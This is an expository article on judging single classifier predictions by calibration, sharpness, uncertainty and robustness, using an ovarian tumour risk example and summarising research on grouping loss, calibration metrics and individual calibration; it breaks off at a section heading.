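# Calibration, sharpness, uncertainty and robustness: four ways to judge a single classification

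## What do the four notions say about one prediction?

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and returns one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a tumour malignant or benign. A probabilistic classifier also returns a probability for each class. Researchers use four notions to judge how far to trust the result: calibration, sharpness, predictive uncertainty and robustness.

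The four notions come from different fields. Meteorologists developed many of the methods for checking probability forecasts, as Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery recount in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007). The systematic study of small input changes that alter a classifier's answer began in computer security, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). All four notions can apply to the same classifier, and a prediction can look good by one and bad by another.

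### One patient and a prediction of 0.9

A woman has an ovarian tumour that looks suspicious on an ultrasound scan, and her doctor must decide whether to send her to a gynaecological cancer surgeon. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) build their discussion of medical risk models around this decision in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. Their preferred model uses six facts: the patient's age, the largest diameter of the tumour, the share of it that is solid tissue, the blood level of the marker CA125, whether both ovaries have tumours, and whether the tumour has small outgrowths with blood flow. Suppose a classifier takes these six values for this woman and returns 0.9 for "malignant" and 0.1 for "benign".

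The woman is the *instance*, the case to classify, and the six values are her *features*. The pair 0.9 and 0.1 is the *predicted distribution*. The predicted class is usually the one with the highest probability, here "malignant", and its probability, 0.9, is the classifier's *confidence*.

The right decision can differ from the predicted class. In standard decision theory, as set out in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025), a doctor should act once the probability of disease passes a threshold that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Missing a cancer is worse than an unnecessary referral, so the threshold for ovarian tumours is low, and Barreñada and colleagues give 0.1 as a common value. A patient with a predicted probability of 0.2 would have the predicted class "benign" but still get a recommendation for surgery.

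The natural standard for judging the 0.9 is the *true class probability*, which is the probability of malignancy given the woman's features. Loosely, it is the share of tumours that would be malignant in an endless supply of women with the same six feature values. Nobody can look it up because, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) stress in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, data contain only outcomes. A hospital record lists a tumour as malignant or benign, without the probability that it would be malignant.

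The true class probability is true only relative to a set of features. A person belongs to indefinitely many groups, and Barreñada and colleagues point out that choosing different features puts the same patient in a different group with a different risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives the well-known example of Angelina Jolie, who learned that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. That figure presumably came from statistics on women with a particular gene mutation, and doctors who sorted patients into other categories could have reached another figure without anyone making an error. Likewise, a seventh measurement on the woman with the ovarian tumour could change her true class probability.

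The classifier's probabilities come from *training data*, here the records of earlier patients with known diagnoses. Its developers then measure its performance on *test data*, a separate set of such records. People often assume that both sets, and the patients who come later, follow the same pattern. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is used on. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, give the example of a classifier that learns from one hospital's patients and is then used at another hospital. Even if it modelled the first hospital's patients perfectly, its performance would suffer at the second.

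Shift can also arise within one hospital. All the Leuven patients in the data of Barreñada and colleagues had undergone surgery. If a classifier trained on such women is then used to help decide who should have surgery, the mix of tumours may well be milder than in its training data.

### The other 1%

Suppose the classifier is right for 99% of the test patients. Detavernier and De Bock observe that someone who faces a high-stakes prediction also wants to know whether it belongs to the other 1%. They can't learn this from the accuracy figure, because it is the same for every prediction, including the roughly ten in 1,000 that are wrong.

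A score of 0.9 does not show that the case resembles the training data either. Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) note in *UQMIA*, a tutorial on medical imaging, that standard neural networks produce scores that add up to one for every input, including inputs quite unlike the training data. For example, a network for chest X-rays will return class probabilities for a photograph of a cat. Confident errors can harm patients because they give a doctor no reason to look again, whereas a doctor who sees that a prediction is uncertain may ask for a second reading or another test.

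### The four notions

*Calibration* is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the patients given a 0.9 probability of a malignant tumour, nine in ten should have one. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the predicted distribution is, whatever the outcome. *Predictive uncertainty* is how unsure the prediction is, or ought to be. *Robustness* is how much the patient's features, or the classifier's learned probabilities, could change before the predicted class changes.

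| Notion | What it judges | What data it needs | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Many predictions together | Many cases with known classes | Errors in opposite directions cancel among patients with the same score |
| Sharpness | One prediction | The predicted distribution alone | A concentrated distribution can favour the wrong class |
| Predictive uncertainty | One prediction | The predicted distribution, and often several models | All the models can share one flaw |
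| Robustness | One prediction | The classifier and a set of allowed changes | A stable prediction can be wrong, and the allowed changes may leave out the one that happens |

Sharpness is the easiest of the four to compute. Gneiting and colleagues define it as a property of the forecasts only, so the calculation needs just the two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (Syrjänen, 2025) proposes a scale on which 0 is an even split and 1 is certainty, and the woman's prediction scores 0.8. The score would be the same if her tumour were benign, or if a programmer had accidentally swapped the two labels.

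Estimates of uncertainty often start from the same two numbers. The common measure is Shannon entropy, which for two classes ranges from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even split). For this prediction it is about 0.47 bits, but that figure does not show where the uncertainty comes from. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two main kinds of uncertainty together, gives the usual distinction: *aleatoric* uncertainty is what would remain for someone who knew the true class probabilities, and *epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities.

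If 0.9 is right for the woman's features, one in ten women like her has a benign tumour. More patient records won't reduce the resulting uncertainty about her, although another test on her might. If the training data included only three patients who resembled her, the 0.9 could be far off, and that uncertainty is epistemic. Researchers often look for it by training several models and comparing their predictions. The average alone doesn't show how much the predictions differ, since it can be 0.9 whether ten models all return 0.9 or their outputs range from 0.8 to 1.

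Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can all be wrong in the same way. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of predictive uncertainty, points out that the standard way of splitting entropy into its two parts assumes that the chosen family of models can represent the real process. Ten models that share a wrong assumption about how tumour size relates to cancer may agree closely and all be wrong by about the same amount.

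The person computing robustness has more to do, because they must first decide which changes count. Brau and colleagues point out that nobody can measure or prove robustness without defining a "small" change. With images, researchers can limit how much the pixel values change. A small change is harder to define for the woman's features. It is not obvious whether five years of age is a larger change than five millimetres of tumour, and "both ovaries have tumours" can only be true or false.

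Those questions concern *input robustness*. *Model robustness* keeps the woman's features fixed and varies the distribution that the classifier learned. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, motivate it by the many ways the learned distribution can differ from the real one, including through distribution shift and randomness in training. A large value of either kind is evidence only of stability. According to Brau and colleagues, when a classifier is confidently wrong about a patient, a mathematical guarantee of robustness only ensures that it stays confidently wrong for every similar input.

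Calibration is the only one of the four notions that requires outcomes to compute, and it concerns numbers of cases. Of 100 events with a prediction of 0.9, about 90 should occur. In Höltgen's account, calibration gives that count without identifying which 90. The count helps a hospital plan operating time, but it is much less useful to the woman in the consulting room because, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues put it, calibration controls averages, and individual probabilities can still vary around them.

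The four notions are more independent than they may seem. In the ovarian data of Barreñada and colleagues, 37% of the tumours were malignant. A classifier that returned 0.37 for every woman, whatever her scan showed, would be perfectly calibrated on a population with that rate. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, uses a predictor of this kind to show that calibration is distinct from both accuracy and informativeness. A forecast can also be sharp but uncalibrated, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes such forecasts as untrustworthy. A hospital could easily miss a less extreme case. Gopalan and Hu imagine a classifier that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for a small group with a certain medical history. The group is too small to affect the overall error much, but its members still get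 bad probabilities.

### Numbers for a patient and numbers for a classifier

Some quantities in this field describe a classifier, and others describe a single prediction. Their names are often so similar that readers confuse them. Accuracy describes a classifier, as does the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of cases with similar confidence. Entropy describes a single prediction, as does the *robust radius*, the size of the smallest change to an instance's features that alters its predicted class.

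With robustness, the two levels are easy to confuse. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes local robustness, around one input, from global robustness, across the whole space of inputs. Published results usually concern a whole classifier. A standard figure is *robust accuracy*, which Brau and colleagues define as the probability that a case is both correctly classified and robust to every change up to a fixed size. Developers worried about deliberate manipulation quote this figure as "accuracy under attack", although in practice they can often only estimate it.

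Suppose the tumour classifier has a robust accuracy of 80%. A patient cannot tell from this whether she is among the remaining 20%, which includes both wrong predictions and predictions that are right but fragile. She could use her own robust radius to judge whether her prediction is fragile, but not whether it is wrong, because computing the radius does not require knowing her diagnosis. Robust accuracy does require labelled cases, because it counts correct answers.

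Averaging an instance-level number, such as entropy or radius, over a test set gives a classifier-level one, but the individual values cannot be recovered from the mean. Calibration has no individual value to average, since one patient either has a malignant tumour or does not, and neither outcome matches a predicted probability of 0.9.

Instance-level measures such as entropy and radius need to be tested on many cases before anyone should rely on them. The woman's entropy of 0.47 bits describes only her prediction. To learn whether low-entropy predictions tend to be correct, developers need many patients with known diagnoses, so they can check whether the wrong predictions are the ones with high entropy or a small radius.

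### How much uncertainty there is, and how much there could be

*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) contrasts two ways to assess a single prediction. Uncertainty quantification tries to estimate how much uncertainty there is, while robustness quantification, the paper's name for measuring model robustness, determines how much epistemic uncertainty there could be before the prediction changes.

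The robustness of a classification can be calculated without knowing how far the classifier's learned distribution is from the real one, just as an engineer can work out the load a bridge will bear without knowing which lorry comes next. For the woman with the tumour, estimating the gap between the learned distribution and the real one at her hospital is a separate job.

That gap is hard to estimate when her hospital differs from the one that supplied the training data. Detavernier and De Bock argue that nobody can measure it without labelled cases from the new hospital, even if the classifier learned the old hospital's distribution perfectly. But the prediction's tolerance depends only on the classifier, her features and the allowed changes, so a developer can compute it on the first day at a new hospital.

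This advantage is real but limited. A tolerance is reassuring only if the actual gap is smaller, and the size of that gap is unknown. Robustness to errors in the model also does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Detavernier and De Bock accept that robustness quantification has no use when the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones, because the predicted distribution is then already the best possible assessment. If that distribution gives 0.6 for "malignant", then "malignant" is the best available prediction, but it is still wrong for four in ten of the women who receive it.

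## Can a single prediction be calibrated?

If women who receive a prediction of "malignant" at 0.6 have true probabilities of malignancy that average 0.6, the prediction is wrong for about four in ten of them. Checking calibration is the usual way to test that average, and it requires outcomes from a group of patients. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single case can match its predicted probability perfectly only if that probability is exactly 0 or 1.

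### Three versions of the definition

Let S be the predicted distribution, Sₖ the probability it gives to class k, and Y the actual class. Suppose the tumour classifier had three classes (benign, borderline and malignant) and returned 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a patient. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, set out three versions of calibration, here from the strictest to the loosest:

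- *Joint calibration* requires P(Y = k | S = s) = sₖ for every class k. Of all the women who receive exactly 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, 70% have a benign tumour, 20% a borderline one and 10% a malignant one.
- *Classwise calibration* requires P(Y = k | Sₖ = sₖ) = sₖ for every class k. Of all the women who receive 0.1 for "malignant", whatever their other two numbers, 10% have a malignant tumour.
- *Top-label calibration* requires P(the predicted class is correct | confidence = s) = s. Of all the women whose predicted class has a probability of 0.7, whichever class it is, 70% have that class.

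The looser versions exist because data are scarce. A test set of a few thousand patients may not contain two who received the same three probabilities, so nobody can check joint calibration on it directly. Top-label calibration is the most common version in practice, according to Lane, but it leaves the smaller probabilities unchecked. This gap is serious for ovarian tumours, because doctors may act on a probability of 0.1.

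With two classes, the joint and classwise versions are equivalent, but the top-label version is still weaker because it pools the women who receive 0.8 for "benign" with those who receive 0.8 for "malignant". Overconfidence about one class can therefore offset underconfidence about the other.

### The expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier is from meeting the top-label definition. A developer sorts the test cases into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the cases.

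Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.8 for ten patients and is right about six of them. It has confidence 0.6 for another ten and is right about eight. The gaps are |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.2 and |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.2, and each group has half the weight, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. Yet the mean confidence over all 20 patients is 0.7, and so is the accuracy, at 14 out of 20. A developer who compared only these two averages would find nothing wrong. (Some papers square the gaps before averaging, which gives 0.04 here. ECE figures from different papers are comparable only if both use the same version.)

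Twenty patients are far too few to test calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier can look miscalibrated in small groups. If it assigned a probability of 0.7 to its prediction in each of ten cases, it would be right about exactly seven of them only 27% of the time, and the gap between its accuracy and 0.7 would average about 0.11. In a group of 1,000, the average gap would be about 0.01.

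Real classifiers return scores such as 0.8134, which few other cases share, so developers sort the scores into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width. Wide bins hide errors. If the developer in the example used a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the ECE would fall from 0.2 to 0. Narrow bins contain few cases, so their estimates are noisy. Two teams that choose different bins can therefore report different ECEs for the same classifier on the same data.

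*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a theorem that no method can estimate the squared ECE accurately for every possible distribution, however large the test set. For example, suppose all scores lie very close to 0.5 and no two are equal. If every outcome is a fair coin toss, the squared calibration error is practically 0. If instead each score has an outcome fixed in advance, half of them 1 and half 0 in no pattern, the squared error is about 0.25. A test set in which no score appears twice looks the same in both cases, so any estimate must be off by about 0.125 or more in one of them. Real classifiers are unlikely to behave like the second case, but a developer has to assume this because such a test set can't confirm it.

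Researchers have proposed many alternatives. Lane counts 82 calibration metrics, with about ten new ones a year since a paper on miscalibrated deep networks increased interest in the subject. One of the newest is Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE, which needs no bins. It sorts the test cases by predicted probability, subtracts each prediction from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and averages the products. If two neighbouring cases both have a prediction of 0.8, but the event occurs 60% of the time at that score, the expected product is (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04, the square of the gap between the prediction and the true frequency. For a calibrated classifier, the expected product is zero.

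With rankECE, developers no longer have to choose bins. Chatterjee and Barber prove that its expected value never exceeds the squared ECE and, with at least four cases, is zero only if the classifier is calibrated, whereas a binned estimate can be zero for a miscalibrated classifier. They also show that the expected value is only slightly below the squared ECE unless the calibration gap rises and falls many times as the score increases. Their general guarantee of precision is loose. With 10,000 test cases, the estimate is guaranteed to be within about 0.03 of its expected value with 95% probability, on a scale where 0.04 corresponds to a gap of 20 percentage points.

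### Two kinds of patient behind one score

A classifier with no calibration error can still give every patient the wrong probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues imagine a calibrated cancer-risk score of 0.6, so 60% of the people who receive it have cancer. Those people could consist of two equal groups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The score is then too low by 0.4 for the first group and too high by 0.4 for the second. Calibration only requires a score to match the average of the true class probabilities among cases that share it, although some textbooks describe it as agreement with the true probabilities themselves.

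The loss from this kind of mixing has a name, *grouping loss*, and a short derivation shows where it sits in the total error. Take the two-class case and measure error by the squared difference between score and outcome, a measure known as the Brier score. Let S now be the predicted probability of cancer, Y the outcome (1 or 0), Q the true class probability, and C the frequency of cancer among everyone with score S, which is the average of Q in that group. Then

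S − Y = (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y).

Square both sides and take the average over all patients. The cross terms disappear, because the outcome Y averages to Q among patients with the same features, and Q averages to C among patients with the same score. What remains is

E(S − Y)² = E(S − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E(Q − Y)².

The terms on the right are the *calibration loss*, the grouping loss and the *irreducible loss*. In the cancer example, S and C are both 0.6, so the calibration loss is 0. Q is 1 for half the patients and 0.2 for the others, so the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The irreducible loss is 0 in the group where everyone has cancer and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the other, or 0.08 on average. The total is 0.24.

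If all these patients had a true class probability of 0.6, the total loss would also be 0.24, all of it irreducible. The scores and outcomes alone are not enough to distinguish the two situations. The irreducible loss reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and the calibration and grouping losses together measure how far the classifier is from the best possible one.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that a classifier can have perfect calibration and the best possible accuracy while almost all of its individual probabilities are wrong. They build examples similar to this one. Suppose half the patients with a calibrated score of 0.7 have a true probability of cancer of 0.55 and the other half 0.85. Cancer is the more likely class for all of them, so the classifier predicts the best class every time, but its probability is off by 0.15 for every patient.

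### Grouping loss in 15 image classifiers

Nobody can compute grouping loss directly, because the formula contains the unknown Q. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound instead. They sort cases into 15 bins by confidence and then look for regions of the feature space where, within one bin, the classifier is right more or less often than average. They use half of the data to choose the regions and the other half to measure how often the classifier is right in each. If these frequencies differ between two regions of the same bin by more than chance would explain, the true probabilities must differ too. The method misses differences within a region, so it gives only a lower bound.

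The method corrects for two effects that inflate the estimated grouping loss. Small regions differ partly by chance, and each bin pools cases with slightly different scores. For a calibrated classifier with 15 bins, the second effect is at most about 0.001.

They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. They tested the classifiers on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of 200 of those classes, including paintings, toys, tattoos and origami figures. They also *recalibrated* each classifier on half of the test images, using a rising curve that maps each confidence to the accuracy observed at that level. The table shows values for five of the classifiers before and after recalibration.

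| Classifier | Accuracy | Calibration loss, before and after | Grouping loss (lower bound), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-16 | 30.1% | 0.044, 0.000 | 0.019, 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 29.0% | 0.017, 0.000 | 0.036, 0.039 |
| Inception | 27.3% | 0.200, 0.000 | 0.006, 0.009 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.4% | 0.057, 0.000 | 0.010, 0.009 |
| AlexNet | 12.6% | 0.063, 0.000 | 0.003, 0.003 |

Recalibration reduced the calibration loss of all 15 to 0.001 or less and left the grouping loss almost unchanged. This is expected because a recalibration curve takes only the score as its input, so two images with the same score before recalibration have the same score afterwards. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that such a curve can never reduce grouping loss, and can increase it if it merges scores that had different accuracies.

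After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny had a grouping loss of at least 0.039, which means that its confidence typically differs from the true probability of being correct by about 0.2 (the square root of 0.039) or more. An ECE computed after recalibration would be close to zero and would not reveal this error. ConvNeXt Tiny also had about twice the grouping loss of ViT B-16 at nearly the same accuracy, so the choice between the two could matter to someone who relies on individual scores.

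A language model showed the same pattern. BART Large received the title of a question from Yahoo Answers and a statement such as "This text is about Science & Mathematics", and returned the probability that the statement was true. On the five topics from its training, it was 88.2% accurate, with a calibration loss of 0.026 and no detectable grouping loss. On five new topics, its accuracy fell to 71.1%, its calibration loss was 0.091 and its grouping loss was at least 0.015. After recalibration, the grouping loss was still at least 0.015.

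On ordinary ImageNet-1K test images, the lower bound on grouping loss was 0.002 or less for each of the 15 image classifiers. This is encouraging for classifiers used on data like their training data, though a lower bound near zero cannot prove that there is no grouping loss. Grouping loss showed up mainly on unfamiliar images. In ImageNet-R, at the same confidence, the classifiers were right more often than average about sketches and less often about embroidery and tattoos.

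### No test for a single case

The grouping-loss method finds groups whose scores are too high or too low. A patient would also want some assurance about the probability she herself received. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) prove in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* that no amount of data can provide this assurance without further assumptions.

Their theorem concerns forecasters that predict a quantity, such as a crime rate, by returning a distribution over its possible values. A forecaster is *individually calibrated* if, for every combination of features, the actual value falls below the predicted 10% point 10% of the time, below the 50% point half the time, and so on. A deterministic forecaster, which always gives the same answer for the same features, can be individually calibrated only by returning the true distribution.

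The theorem assumes that the cases are independent draws from one distribution and that no exact combination of features has a positive probability, so no two cases share all their features. It assumes nothing about how outcomes depend on features. Zhao and colleagues show that if a test based on a finite data set sometimes certifies a forecaster as individually calibrated, there is always another distribution for which the forecaster is badly wrong on almost every input and the test certifies it at least as often. Passing such a test therefore provides no guarantee of individual calibration. No learning method can guarantee an individually calibrated forecaster either, because that guarantee would itself serve as such a test.

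Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) illustrate the difficulty with a simple example in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, similar to the two worlds that prevent us from estimating the ECE. Perhaps the probability of rain is one half every day. Or perhaps God picked a random half of all days before time began, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Each date occurs only once, so we can't tell the two cases apart from weather records. A daily forecast of 0.5 is exactly right in the first case and off by 0.5 every day in the second.

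Classification faces the same obstacle, although the theorem of Zhao and colleagues does not cover it. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2021) explains that with yes-or-no outcomes, a forecaster usually sees one outcome for each set of features and cannot infer a probability from it. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible outcomes, has a similar limit.

If a classifier used only six yes-or-no features, there would be 64 kinds of patient, and a large hospital network could compare the prediction for each kind with the observed frequency. But the tumour classifier uses age, diameter and a blood marker, so few patients have exactly the same features. Developers could round these values into bands, but women within a band may differ in risk. They could instead assume that women with nearly the same features have nearly the same risk, but Zhao and colleagues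 object that such assumptions are hard to verify and help less as the number of features grows. The data can therefore support a claim about one patient only when combined with an assumption that the same data cannot fully check.

Their alternative is a randomized forecaster, which draws a random number for each case and uses it along with the features to produce the forecast. The same person could receive a high forecast on one run and a low one on the next, so the errors average out over the draws rather than across people. A developer can check a sufficient condition for this kind of individual calibration on a finite data set and train a neural network to meet it.

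Individual calibration makes forecasts less sharp. In an experiment on predicting crime rates in US communities, forecasters that Zhao and colleagues trained with more weight on individual calibration were better calibrated for the worst-off fifth of the test data, but their predicted distributions were wider. The loss of sharpness is greatest when outcomes vary a lot among cases with the same features, as diagnoses often do. A forecaster can also be individually calibrated without being useful. Averaging repeated forecasts for one person, which a careful doctor might well want to do, removes the guarantee of calibration. Randomisation makes more sense where people might exploit a predictable error than it does in a clinic.

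### Which group does a patient belong to?

These results assume that a true class probability exists but that the data don't reveal it. Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, doubts that an individual has a single true risk and contrasts two ways to interpret individual risk.

One way to estimate an individual's risk is to use the rate in a group. To find the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year, an insurer looks up the death rate among people of his age, sex and smoking habits. This raises the reference class problem again, because the insurer has to choose which group to use. Dawid illustrates the difficulty with a student called Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Karl's record of failure across all his exams gives one risk, and the record of all other students on the statistics exam gives another. Both records seem relevant, but neither uses all the available information.

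Adding more features to the description of Sam doesn't solve this problem. Fewer people match as the description becomes more detailed, until only Sam is left. Dawid sees little evidence that the rates would stabilize along the way.

The other way goes from the individual to the group. You take the forecasts as given, whatever their source, and check whether they agree with what happens. Dawid describes a series of increasingly strict tests. Suppose it rains every second day and a forecaster always says 50%. The forecasts match the overall frequency, and they also pass the ordinary calibration test, since it rains on half the days with a forecast of 50%. But they fail when tested only on odd-numbered days. The strictest test allows any subset of days that could be picked out using the information the forecaster had at the time, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain.

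If two forecasters use the same information and both pass this last test, their forecasts must converge as the sequence continues. In that sense, group frequencies do determine individual probabilities. But the result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't settle the forecast for any particular day. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass, either. The probabilities also depend on the information used. A forecaster who can measure wind speed as well as rainfall will arrive at different numbers, and both sets can be valid. Dawid concludes that there are no objective individual risks for a forecast to match. A forecast deserves some trust if forecasts from the same source have passed a suitable range of tests.

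Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, applies the reference class problem to a popular argument about fairness. Many authors hold that if a risk score is calibrated among both black and white defendants, a given score "means the same" for every defendant. Hu objects that they give no reason for choosing race as the group that determines what a person's score means. The same defendant also has an age, a job and an address, and the score may be miscalibrated among people who share those. This objection does not rely on the well-known point that a group's rate need not be the probability for each member.

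Hu adds that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because any other predictor is miscalibrated within the group of people it got wrong. This seems too strong, since nobody can identify that group until the outcomes are known, and Dawid's tests rightly exclude such groups. A classifier that returned the true class probabilities would be calibrated within every group definable from its features, yet it would still make mistakes. Even so, the main objection holds, because we learn little about one person from calibration within two or three chosen groups unless we have a reason to prefer those groups to the others the person belongs to.

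### Many groups, rival models and insurance

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, addresses the reference class problem by requiring calibration within a large collection of overlapping groups at once, such as women over 60, women with high CA125, and women with both, instead of in one chosen group. The developer looks for a group in which the average prediction differs from the observed frequency, shifts the predictions for that group, and repeats. If the group makes up a share w of all patients and its average prediction is off by d, the shift lowers the expected squared error by w × d². For example, correcting an error of 0.2 in a tenth of the patients lowers it by 0.004. Since squared error cannot fall below zero, the process must end.

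The groups have to be large enough for a meaningful frequency, so multicalibration doesn't guarantee calibration for each individual. Roth and colleagues note that two models can both be calibrated on the same large collection of groups and still give many people different predictions.

Roth and colleagues show how to use such disagreements. Suppose two tumour models differ by at least 0.2 for a tenth of all patients. The developers split those patients into two groups according to which model gives the higher probability. The larger group contains at least a twentieth of all patients, and the models' average predictions for it are at least 0.2 apart. The observed frequency in that group must therefore differ from one of the averages by at least 0.1. This shows that the model with that average is wrong, and shifting its predictions for the group reduces its squared error by at least 0.05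 × 0.1² = 0.0005. The developers repeat this until the models agree about almost everyone. Roth and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed does not depend on how complex the models are.

This is a good answer to the worry that two equally accurate models might give a patient opposite advice. If the models conflict on many patients, the conflict can be used to improve at least one of them. But Roth and colleagues are clear that this guarantees only that the models will agree, not that they will be right. In the rain example, two forecasters who both say 0.5 every day have nothing to reconcile, even if each day's weather is already determined.

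Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey who is in the 1% of people about whom the models still disagree. Because there are few such cases, an institution can send them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours the person. This may be the most practical idea in the debate, because it treats disagreement between models as a reason to review a particular case.

Zhao and Ermon instead protect the person who acts on a forecast, even if the forecast is wrong. Alice is considering a treatment that is worth $10 to her if it works and costs her $2 if it doesn't. The forecaster gives it a 50% chance, so she expects to gain $4. To insure herself, she makes a bet in which she pays the forecaster $6 if the treatment works and receives $6 if it fails. She now gains $4 either way. The bet is fair if the forecast is right, but if the true probability is only 10%, the forecaster loses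 $4.80 on average.

The forecaster can afford this because it makes many such bets and adjusts its later forecasts to past gains and losses. Zhao and Ermon prove that its average loss then shrinks towards zero, even if some customers try to exploit it. They test the scheme in a simulation of airline passengers who worry about delays, a case it suits well. It is much less suitable for the woman with the tumour, since no side payment makes up for a missed cancer. Alice is also certain only of her total payoff, and her treatment is no more likely to work than before.

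### Calibration at another hospital

Every definition of calibration refers to a population, because the frequencies come from one. In the earlier example, the score of 0.6 is calibrated because half the patients who receive it are certain to have cancer and the other half have a 20% chance. If a second hospital sees the same two kinds of patient, but only a quarter are of the first kind, the frequency of cancer among patients with a score of 0.6 is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. The score is then too high by 0.2 on average, even though the classifier and each patient's true class probability are unchanged.

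Grouping loss makes the classifier's calibration vulnerable to changes in the mix of patients. If every patient with a score of 0.6 had a true class probability of 0.6, no such change could affect calibration at that score. A hospital cannot tell whether this condition holds from a low ECE on its own patients.

People's reactions to a classifier can also change the mix of people it classifies. Zhao and colleagues describe a bank whose average calibration ensures that at most 25% of its approvals go to unqualified customers, as long as applicants resemble those in its data. If unqualified people learn that the bank overrates them, they apply more often, and the guarantee no longer holds.

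The problem is harder when the link between features and disease differs from place to place. If women with the same six feature values have a 90% risk at one hospital and a 70% risk at another, no single prediction from those features can match both. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) studies predictors that must serve several populations at once, and proves that even the predictor with the smallest possible worst-case loss can have different calibration errors in different populations. Better modelling can in principle remove such differences between groups within one population, but some of the disparity across several populations may be unavoidable.

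Experiments by Perez-Lebel and colleagues indicate how much a shift can affect calibration. Of their 15 image classifiers, 14 had a higher calibration loss on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, than on ordinary ImageNet-1K images. The loss rose from 0.001 to 0.057 for ResNet-18 and from 0.004 to 0.044 for ViT B-16. The exception was ConvNeXt Tiny, whose loss fell from 0.028 to 0.017, but it also had the highest grouping loss of the 15. These are older networks and artistic renditions are a severe test, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the problem in a modern medical system. But they show that good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence of good calibration elsewhere.

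Recalibration worked on ImageNet-R because Perez-Lebel and colleagues had the correct labels for thousands of its images. A hospital that adopts a classifier from elsewhere would have to collect diagnoses for its own patients before recalibrating it.

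## What does sharpness tell you?

A tumour classifier that predicts the overall malignancy rate for every woman is calibrated but useless for deciding whom to refer. Researchers often say that such predictions lack *sharpness*, but they use the word for two different quantities. You can calculate one from the predictions alone, but the other also requires the diagnoses.

### Two quantities with one name

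For Gneiting and colleagues, sharpness is the concentration of the predicted distribution. They worked mainly with quantities such as wind speed, where a sharp forecast covers a narrow range. With two classes, let S be the predicted probability of the event. A simple measure of spread is S(1 − S), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that occurs with probability S. It is 0.25 when S is 0.5, 0.09 when S is 0.9 and 0 when S is 1, so a low value means a sharp prediction. For a whole test set, the measure is the average:

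E[S(1 − S)].

The other usage is older. According to Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, Sanders used "sharpness" in 1963 for the variation in outcomes that remains among cases with the same prediction. Let F be the frequency of the event among all cases with score S (the earlier derivation of grouping loss called it C). Sanders's quantity is then

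E[F(1 − F)],

which meteorologists often call *refinement*. In 1973 Murphy split it into two parts. One depends only on the *base rate* b, the frequency of the event among all cases. The other is *resolution*, the variance of F:

Var(F) = E[(F − b)²].

Resolution is high if the event is common among cases with some scores and rare among cases with others.

Several machine-learning papers use "sharpness" for resolution or something close to it. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) defines it as Var(F) and mentions that others call it resolution. *Parity Calibration* (Chung, Rumack and Gupta, 2023) uses the average of F² over bins of similar scores. This equals resolution plus b², so it ranks forecasters on the same cases in the same order as resolution does, but a forecaster who always gives the base rate gets b² instead of 0. Elsewhere, the same paper describes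 predictions close to 0.5 as less sharp, which is how Gneiting and colleagues use the word.

The two formulas differ only in that F replaces S, but nobody can calculate F without outcomes. It is clearer to keep "sharpness" for the concentration of the predictions and to call Var(F) resolution. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, present software that reports "dispersion", the inverse of sharpness, which is harder to misread. (The "sharpness" of a training loss surface, meaning how steeply the training error rises when a network's parameters change, is unrelated.)

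### Proper scoring rules

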